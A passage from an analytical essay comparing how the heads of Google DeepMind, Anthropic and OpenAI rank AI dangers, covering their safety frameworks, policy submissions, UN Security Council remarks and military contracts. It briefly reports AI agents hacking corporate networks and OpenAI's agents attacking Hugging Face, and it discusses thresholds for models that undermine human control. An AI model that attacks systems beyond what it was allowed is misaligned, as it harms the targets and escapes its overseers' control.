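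The researchers chose these areas because each calls for a different kind of remedy, so the list is not a ranking. They do rank mistakes below misuse and misalignment in likelihood, because they expect that testing and other ordinary safety engineering should prevent most severe accidents. They leave out structural risks, which are much harder for a developer to address because they often require new norms or institutions. They also defer the new risks that superintelligence might bring.

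Hassabis did not co-write the paper, but Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, did. The paper is therefore better evidence of how the company divides up the problem than of what Hassabis fears. Still, it suggests that he may keep naming misuse and misalignment because his staff can work on them, and not necessarily because he thinks everything else is less dangerous.

The definition of misuse covers only harm that the developer does not want, so it leaves out some seizures of power. If a company used its own AI to take over a government, that would not be misuse, because the developer intended it, or misalignment, because the system obeyed. It would hardly be a structural risk either, because one chief executive might have prevented it by changing their mind. The same is true of an autocracy that builds its own models and uses them against its citizens.

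Shah and colleagues say that their four areas don't cover everything, so this gap isn't a mistake, but it is a large one for anyone who shares Amodei's main fear. Their remedies for misuse, which Google DeepMind applies through its safety framework, include guarding the model against theft, monitoring users and restricting access, but none of these restrains whoever controls access.

### The July 2026 essay

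In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis gave the dangers a rough timetable: cyberattacks now, nuclear and biological threats perhaps soon, and the problem of controlling self-improving systems later. He added "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time". He does not say that the later dangers are smaller. Axios' interview with him about the essay, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describes the biological and nuclear threats he has in mind as "far graver" than today's cyberattacks.

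Hassabis doesn't explain what he means by a nuclear threat. Amodei worries that AI could find submarines and make deterrence fail. Hassabis pairs nuclear risks with biological ones, as things that may emerge when models become more capable, which suggests he is thinking of someone using AI to help make a weapon. If so, he leaves war between states off his list of dangers, although he signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018.

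His remedy is a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class".

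Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the national security tests during the review, which could begin up to 30 days before release. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months, and would eventually write some of them in secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

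Hassabis would also let the body coordinate "a slowdown in development" among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. Unlike Amodei, who called for a slowdown two months later, he did not limit it to the length of the American lead over China. He doesn't say what would happen if Chinese companies didn't slow down too. Perhaps he expects them to join, or fears a Chinese lead less than Amodei does.

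Kim, in *Sand vs. protein*, doubts that a scheme led by big technology companies could prevent an existential catastrophe. Kim cites a report in which the AI Futures Project, a think tank, argues that only laws and agreements made jointly by the United States and China would be enough. "Self-regulation" is a slightly harsh description of the plan, since Axios reports that Hassabis wants most of the board to be independent and the body to answer to the US government. The objection about China is stronger, because an American body could keep a Chinese model out of the American market but could not make a Chinese company stop training.

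### Open models within 18 months

In the same interview, Hassabis called today's cyber risks "warning shots". He said that within 18 months (around the start of 2028), open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same cyber abilities, as well as biological and nuclear ones. A developer can't take back such a model after publishing it. He also stressed that more powerful closed models from the leading companies, presumably including his own, would bring risks.

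His plan seems poorly suited to addressing this warning. It covers both open and closed models but exempts any model below the frontier, such as one from a start-up or a university. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes the exemption as a way to avoid the charge of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they regulate. Hassabis also wants the body to update its benchmarks for the frontier as AI improves. If that raises the threshold, an open model in 2028 could have every dangerous ability of the best models of 2026 and still be exempt from testing.

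The body could fix this by tying some thresholds to the danger itself, such as the ability to help a beginner make a virus, and never raising them. But a rule about the American market cannot stop someone from downloading a model that a company publishes abroad. If Hassabis is right about the 18 months, the most important part of his plan is the international agreement he hopes will follow, which he describes in the least detail.

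### A race that makes every danger worse

Hassabis names no state as a threat in the essay, but he describes "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress has outpaced understanding. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, he had explained how this race does harm (transcript in McDowell, 2026). AI companies, he said, are competing for survival while the United States and China compete with each other. Making a model safer takes time, so anyone who skips that work gains an advantage. Every company might prefer that all of them took more care, but none wants to do so alone.

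Hassabis called this a "prisoners' dilemma". He said that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it had taken perhaps ten years longer. Meanwhile, they could have used specialised systems to cure diseases.

The disagreement with Amodei was clearest at Davos, where the two men shared a stage. Both said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei said he worried about states misusing AI, which was why he had been so concerned about "the CCP, other authoritarian governments". He argued that "geopolitical adversaries" made an enforceable slowdown very hard, and compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He said that without those sales, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out.

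Hassabis also mentioned China, but as one side of a competition between "US and China primarily". He wanted an international understanding on "minimum safety standards for deployment", and thought a slightly slower pace would be good if countries and companies could coordinate it. He called the technical risks "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He sees rivalry as dangerous because it takes away that time. Amodei agrees, but he also fears what the rival would do after winning.

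When discussing what governments should do about the economy, Hassabis said that what kept him up at night was the loss of meaning and purpose after AGI arrives. He thought this might be harder to solve than sharing out the wealth. He repeated this comparison, one of his few explicit ones, at Stanford. Both times he was assuming that the technical problems had already been solved, so he was not ranking the loss of meaning above bioweapons.

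### Low priority or diplomatic silence

Hassabis may say little about authoritarian power because he ranks it low, or he may fear it but keep quiet because the agreement he wants needs China's signature.

Several facts support the diplomatic explanation. He has asked for international rules in nearly every statement since the Paris summit. At SXSW he called cooperation "the most important thing", though difficult in the present geopolitical climate, according to Hindustan Times' *Global cooperation on AI necessary but 'difficult' in today's geopolitical context*. By staying silent, he also gave up an easy argument, since he briefed the Trump administration on his plan before publishing it and could have presented it as a way to beat China.

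In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, Hassabis co-wrote a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. A month later he said Britain should be at the forefront of AI "geopolitically to influence how these technologies end up getting deployed", as Silicon reports in *DeepMind's Hassabis Urges UK To Expand AI Ambitions*. Both statements suggest he cares which governments lead in AI, though the blog post also defended Google's decision.

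But diplomacy explains only why he doesn't name China, not why he says so little about the danger itself. He could warn against mass surveillance, or against any government or company with unchecked power, without accusing anyone. Altman did roughly that in *The Gentle Singularity*, when he wrote that superintelligence should not be too concentrated with any person, company or country.

Hassabis came closest at Stanford, where he said it was "obviously not correct" for only a few people, companies or nations to benefit from AI. He was talking about sharing wealth, however, which a dictator could also do. Dagens PS's *Han är vassast på AI* reports his view that AI needs several centres of development or the risks become too great. Several centres would spread power a little, but his view also supports keeping a laboratory in London.

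Hassabis also did not say how far American companies could safely slow down, which suggests that he ranks authoritarian power lower than Amodei does. He would have had a strong reason to set that limit if he thought a Chinese victory would be one of the worst outcomes. Most likely, he would prefer democracies to lead but sees AI mainly as a technical problem that rivalry makes harder to solve. This is uncertain because the moderator at Davos asked Amodei, not Hassabis, about geopolitical risk. Hassabis's answer to whether he would accept a slowdown that let China take the lead would be much better evidence.

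### After he gave up the chief executive's post

In August 2026 Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind's daily operations (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis's statements since then are still good evidence of his own views, but weaker evidence of what the company will do.

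In October he used the phrase "warning shots" again, this time about AI agents that had hacked corporate networks. He told a summit in Dublin that the incidents had been minor because "systems aren't that powerful yet", but that they could become major within the next couple of years. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* also reports that he wanted a certification process proportionate to the risks, and eventually an international standards body. In July he had described control of self-improving systems as "on the horizon". His October remarks did not strictly contradict that timetable, because agents can hack networks without improving themselves, but he now expected serious trouble from autonomous AI fairly soon.

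His last statement of this kind that year supported a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He had spoken to Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wanted the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, to agree on four principles, which 10 Downing Street sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

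Hassabis endorsed Burnham's message on X the next day. According to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), he called human oversight and regularly updated safety and security standards essential and said he looked forward to working with governments. Burnham's principles cover both dangers Hassabis usually names and, like Hassabis's essay, do not single out any country.

| Date and text | First-named danger | Explicit comparison | Main policy request |
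|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, *Statement on AI Risk* | Extinction from AI, by no particular route | Reducing the risk belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority | Make it a global priority |
| February 2025, Axios interview in Paris | Bad actors who repurpose general technology | None reported | International rules |
| June 2025, CNN interview | Bad actors who repurpose general technology | Misuse and loss of control are more worrying than job losses | An international agreement on how to use AI |
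| December 2025, Axios summit | Cyberattacks on energy and water systems | None reported | Build defences quickly |
| January 2026, Davos panel | Self-improving systems, in passing | Loss of meaning may be harder to solve than economic disruption | Minimum safety standards and, if possible, a slower pace |
| February 2026, India summit | Bad actors who misuse AI | None reported | International cooperation, or at least minimum standards |
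| May 2026, Stanford talk | Harmful uses of a dual-purpose technology | Questions of meaning and purpose are even harder than economic ones | Regulation that adapts quickly |
| July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI* | Cyberattacks | None, since the order is one of time | A US standards body, with review before release and a possible slowdown |
| October 2026, Dublin summit | Hacking by AI agents | None reported | Certification in proportion to the risk |
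| December 2026, post on X | Risks from faster AI progress, of no particular kind | None reported | Human oversight and regularly updated standards |

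## The three companies answering the same questions

Some of the differences between Amodei, Altman and Hassabis may come from what people asked them. At Davos the moderator raised geopolitics with Amodei but not with Hassabis, and Altman gave his clearest ranking only because someone at a banking conference asked what worried him. Comparing them is fairer where they had the same task or audience. All three companies have published a safety framework. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each told the White House what they wanted from its AI policy. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council at the same meeting.

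### What the safety frameworks test for

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit* describes it as the first policy of its kind. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in much the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold, tests new models against it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold or comes too close for the company to rule out that it has.

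In biology, for example, OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

| Company and version | Misuse it tests for | Other dangers it tests for | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
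| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by AI systems with extensive access; automated research in key fields | Stronger safeguards, and published reports on the remaining risk |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that speeds up its own improvement | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level |
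| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI that speeds up AI research; models that might undermine human control | Better protection against theft, and a safety review before release |

None of the three companies has a threshold for seizure of power or for war, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one that comes close. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as robotics and weapons development, because very fast progress there could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. This concern is about states, but the threshold depends only on whether AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour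 in high-stakes settings. That could include propaganda, one of the four tools Amodei thinks a repressive government would use.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a similar category, persuasion, which Altman had told the Senate seven months earlier was one of his greatest concerns. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying it would deal with the problem through rules for users, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Altman was still worried about AI's power to persuade that October. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. It is the only one of the three companies with a threshold for manipulation, one of the main tools for seizing power, though its leader says the least about that danger.

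All three frameworks cover biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. This is probably because the companies test for what they can measure, since frameworks based on the leaders' rankings would differ at least as much as the leaders do. OpenAI openly makes measurability a requirement. It tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without AI, and either too sudden or too permanent to put right afterwards. Seizure of power would meet most of these requirements, and its permanence seems to be one of Amodei's main reasons for fearing it, but it would fail the requirement that a danger be measurable.

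Even if testers knew the user's intentions, they could not tell from the model alone how much power it would give that user over others. A biological test measures whether people who could not make a virus before can make one with the model's help, and one success could be a catastrophe whatever everyone else has. Power, however, depends on what others have. If a model doubled every country's ability to plan a war, no country would necessarily gain on the others, but if only one country had the model, a much smaller improvement might decide the war. To tell these cases apart, testers would need to know who will and won't have the model, and which courts, soldiers or rivals could stop the people in charge.

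The safeguards would not help much either, because they keep out strangers and thieves, while a general with a contract or a company executive would already have authorised access.

Companies also leave out abuse of power when they tell governments what to measure. In its statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic asked governments to help measure cyberattacks, autonomy and the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not abuse of power, even though Amodei put authoritarian power first in the same statement. Abuse of power is also missing from the four areas of Amodei's June 2026 testing proposal, listed in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), and from the tests that Hassabis proposed.

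The missing thresholds are therefore weak evidence that a company is unconcerned about authoritarian power or war. A company can address those dangers mainly by choosing its customers and limiting how they use its AI.

In their frameworks, all three companies leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put its safeguards in place, but since February 2026 it has made that kind of delay depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, although it says it would announce this publicly. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the measures in its framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

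### What they asked of the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan to secure American dominance in AI, so all three companies had a reason to mention competition with China. Google responded as a whole corporation, so its submission is weak evidence of what Hassabis thinks.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Government tests of models for biological and cyber risks | A voluntary partnership with the federal government | A federal framework for the most capable models, centred on national security |
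| Export controls | Stricter limits and more action against smuggling | Keep limits on China, but help allies to buy American AI | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud companies less |
| State laws | No request | Federal relief from state rules | Federal law to override a patchwork of state rules |
| Copyright | No request | Freedom to train on copyrighted material | Exceptions that allow training on publicly available material |
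| Government purchasing | Faster adoption throughout the government | Faster approval, and custom models for national security | Simpler approval and purchasing |
| Main danger behind the requests | Biological and cyber misuse, and adversaries with powerful AI | Chinese leadership in AI | Loss of American competitiveness |

OpenAI tied nearly all its requests to authoritarian power. It wanted to protect people's access to AI from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers will train on whatever they like, and that if American companies cannot do the same, they will have less data and fall behind, giving the Chinese government the advantage.

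This fits the concern Altman had expressed a month earlier in *Three Observations*, where he contrasted individual empowerment with authoritarian surveillance. But the argument would also justify exempting American companies from almost any law that a Chinese competitor ignores. To make it persuasive, OpenAI would have to show that paying for the material, or doing without some of it, would shrink America's lead enough to matter.

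Anthropic, by contrast, linked its requests to specific dangers. It expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It wanted government experts to test models, including foreign ones, for abilities that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it argued for tighter chip controls so that adversaries would not get such systems first. The submission opens with testing, whereas Amodei had put authoritarian power ahead of biological weapons in his Paris statement weeks earlier. The submission's order proves little, since it makes detailed proposals on both subjects.

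Anthropic's silence on copyright is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. Anthropic also trains on large amounts of text, and it would have benefited from the changes OpenAI and Google requested without having to request them itself.

Google wrote less about catastrophe than the other two companies. It argued that the export rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups according to how freely they could buy advanced American chips, put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. It also argued that the law should not hold a developer responsible for everything its customers do with a model, because the developer often knows little about how they use it. This argument has some merit, but someone other than the developer would then have to prevent the most dangerous uses, and it is not obvious who would do so when the customer is a government.

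The companies differed least on government purchasing. All three wanted the US government to buy and use more AI, and none made this conditional on new limits on domestic surveillance. Ten months later, Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might seize power. Anthropic could consistently sell software that processes veterans' claims while fearing software that reads everyone's messages, but it did not use its submission to ask for a rule separating the two. Perhaps it judged that an administration seeking dominance would not listen, or perhaps Amodei did not yet rank the danger at home as high.

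### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council at a meeting France had called. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, the other briefers were Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. Nobody from Google DeepMind briefed the Council, so the comparison leaves out Hassabis.

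Altman spoke after Bengio and told the Council that he largely agreed with him but saw two main dangers instead of Bengio's three. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, the two were losing control of the future to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands. The danger Altman left out was presumably deliberate misuse, since neither of his two covers a terrorist with a pathogen.

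This is better evidence than an ordinary list, because Altman had a longer one in front of him and shortened it. It also differs from his answer at the Federal Reserve in July 2025, when he put a hostile actor with superintelligence first and called loss of control less of a concern. The second danger partly overlaps with that earlier fear, because a state that got superintelligence first would have the concentrated power he described. But he no longer presented a bioweapon or an attack on the power grid as the main danger.

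The attack on Hugging Face gave Altman a good reason to rank loss of control higher. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, he urged great caution about AI that helps develop better AI, because progress might then become too fast for people to follow or intervene. The meeting's subject may also have encouraged him. A European diplomat said beforehand that its main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

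The subject did not require that order, however, since Amodei began with misuse. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, he saw two main risks: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. Eleven days earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had listed loss of control first. He called AI the most important global security issue facing the world, but did not rank either risk above the other.

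The reversal probably has more to do with what the Council could agree on. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) summarises Amodei's three suggestions. Countries could start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could also build evaluations that keep pace with AI development, and set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Putting bioterrorism first leads naturally to the easiest of these agreements. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had also warned the Council about biological misuse in July 2023, so the message was already familiar there.

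### A narrow ban and a broad standard

Amodei's ban looks modest because most countries already accept something close to it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to keep them from terrorists. Using AI to make them is therefore already illegal in most cases. A new agreement would add something if it required companies to stop their AI from helping to make these weapons, or required countries to check that companies did so. The convention has no inspection system, and checking software is harder than counting missiles.

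The ban could also cover more than Amodei's example of bioterrorists suggests. The example was tactful because he was speaking to governments, and no government would defend bioterrorists. That month Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report before publication, said it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A state program of that kind belongs with war or authoritarian power rather than with misuse by small groups.

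Altman's proposals were broader. He wanted national and international standards for measuring what models can do, judging whether safeguards are sufficient and keeping people in charge of increasingly independent systems. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for governments, companies and experts to share information about threats.

These proposals address his first danger much better than his second. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should train a model only if they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, the first rule would probably stop all work on the most advanced models, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second is more practical, but it depends on who judges whether the case is strong.

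He offered no comparable test for concentrated power, so a model could pass every test he described and still belong to one company, including his own. He told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", and that the standards should not entrench established companies. He also wanted the most important decisions to go through democratic processes.

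Delangue was the only one of the three executives to make an explicit comparison. He said the "biggest risk" was not powerful AI but its "asymmetry", as dpa-AFX reports. He meant that attackers might have stronger AI than their targets, and that a handful of companies and countries might have stronger AI than the rest. His remedy was open-source models, which Hugging Face hosts as part of its business, but he also had evidence from the company's own experience. Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, so safeguards against misuse had hindered the victim of an attack.

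### What they said about states

The United States and China, both permanent members of the Council, had representatives in the chamber. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei had written that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. dpa-AFX's report on his speech doesn't mention this limit. He told the delegates to put their differences aside because "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone."

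Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, write that Altman and Amodei both also wanted to prevent the concentration of AI's power in one company or country. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* gives the same impression. But both articles quote only Altman on this point. Amodei's quoted remarks are about managing the risks rather than who may own the technology. So there is fairly good evidence that Altman raised seizure of power and only thin evidence that Amodei did, although Amodei has written far more about it elsewhere.

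Altman named no country either, according to IT之家's detailed account. He said that rivals who disliked one another had cooperated on powerful technologies before and had to do so again. In July 2024, by contrast, he had described a race that the democratic world needed to win. He still preferred some forms of government to others. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting "governments accountable to the people that they serve" to shape the decisions, and few democrats would describe the Chinese government that way.

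He also warned that anyone claiming to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence*, 2026). The warning could apply to Beijing, to Washington, or to Amodei, who told the same meeting that his company had the best record in the industry for preventing these risks. It also applies to Amodei's coalition of democracies and to the plan in Altman's own 2024 article, because both depend on trusting one side with the lead.

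Neither man seems to have said much about war, a strange omission in front of the body that exists to prevent wars. The diplomat quoted before the meeting thought the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. No executive answers that question in IT之家's account of Altman's speech or dpa-AFX's summary of the meeting. Amodei had also given accidental war little attention in January, so the audience can't fully explain his silence.

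The audience thus appears to have affected what the two men said about states more than the order in which they listed the dangers. Amodei reversed misuse and loss of control, but this is a minor change because he has listed them both ways without calling either order a ranking. He had already left seizure of power off his list on 12 September. In front of the Council he also left out China, and with it the condition on which his plan for slowing down depended.

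The replies complicate that condition. In January Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". At the Council, the United States refused most clearly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and closer cooperation. Fu made no specific promises, so his remarks do not show that Beijing would accept a limit. But Amodei has always treated the autocracies as the obstacle to an agreement, and his own government was at least as large an obstacle that day.

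### Bengio's objection to the race

Bengio went further than the executives and challenged their main reason for continuing. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he argued that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, have no convincing technical solution, and excuse themselves by saying they are locked in a race. He told the Council not to accept this excuse, saying that the race is a product of the companies' own choices and "not a law of nature." He also said the companies can slow down, which they had said they would do if they could.

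Altman said that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it from acting carefully. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the short time since their leaders called for a slower pace. Those releases don't break a promise to slow down, but they make it hard to check whether the companies are keeping it.

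The obvious defence is that a free choice can achieve little. In the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis describes, the outcome depends on every player's choice, so no player can determine it alone.

That defence works for one company but much less well for several acting together. Only a few companies lead the field, and their chief executives know one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to set up a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. They may need the government's permission to agree to limit how fast they develop AI, but if they can design shared tests, they can presumably discuss a shared pace. The escape clauses in their safety frameworks also look worse, because each company has reserved the right to weaken its safeguards in response to what the others do, when together they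 could have promised not to.

China is the harder problem, because an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of authoritarian power could accept everything Bengio says about Silicon Valley and still refuse to give up the lead over China. Bengio replies that the race threatens every nation, whatever their rivalries. That is convincing if loss of control is the most likely way for the race to end badly. But if the Chinese government controlling obedient AI is more likely, slowing down alone remains risky, and Bengio would have to show that China can be persuaded to slow down too.

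## Military contracts and the limits each company set

Few customers could do more with a powerful AI model than an army. The companies' safety frameworks do not restrict authorised customers, so what an army may do with a model depends mainly on its contract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to different limits, which are a better guide than their leaders' speeches to how each company weighs war and government abuse of AI.

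### Google's ban on weapons and its removal

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly made it a condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. Outsiders know these terms only from interviews and press reports. In July 2018, Hassabis signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which holds that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". Its signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

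Google had published its own AI principles a month earlier. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, in which Google's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Under the principles, Google would not build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

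That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The withdrawal looks costly, although Google also admitted that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it might not have won.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not build. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but rules out no particular use. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

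This is a reasonable argument for selling AI to democratic armies but a poor one for dropping the ban on abusive surveillance, because a company can help democracies stay ahead and still refuse to help them spy on their own citizens. Amodei took roughly that position a year later.

In 2024 about 200 of Hassabis's employees at Google DeepMind signed a letter, reported by Time, asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. But in July 2025 Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that December its Gemini models became the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

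### OpenAI's first defence work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The version that replaced it still banned developing weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old rule was broad enough to prohibit software that protected an army hospital's records, so replacing it did not necessarily lead to work on weapons.

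By December 2024, however, OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both "warfighting" and administration.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the order, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic made a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

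The rules for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The order came under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

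When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

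Amodei publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

### Who decides what is allowed

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued more soberly that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

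There is a good democratic argument against letting companies set these limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei. If every supplier added its own moral rules, the limits on American power would depend on which companies had won the contracts. A less scrupulous chief executive could use that freedom to serve his own politics.

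The Pentagon's second argument was about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception to a limit. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports that Anthropic submitted to a court identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Judge Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

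Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that the law had fallen behind, because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". Since agencies may legally buy personal data in bulk, terms allowing "all lawful uses" would permit much of what the limit was meant to prevent. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could kill people.

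The Pentagon could reply that Congress should close gaps in the law, and Amodei agrees, since he later proposed legislation on both subjects. The two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. A company that refuses to sell doesn't stop the government from doing anything if the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, which weakens his claim that one company was seizing a veto. The claim would be stronger if every leading developer refused together.

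### OpenAI's agreement for classified work

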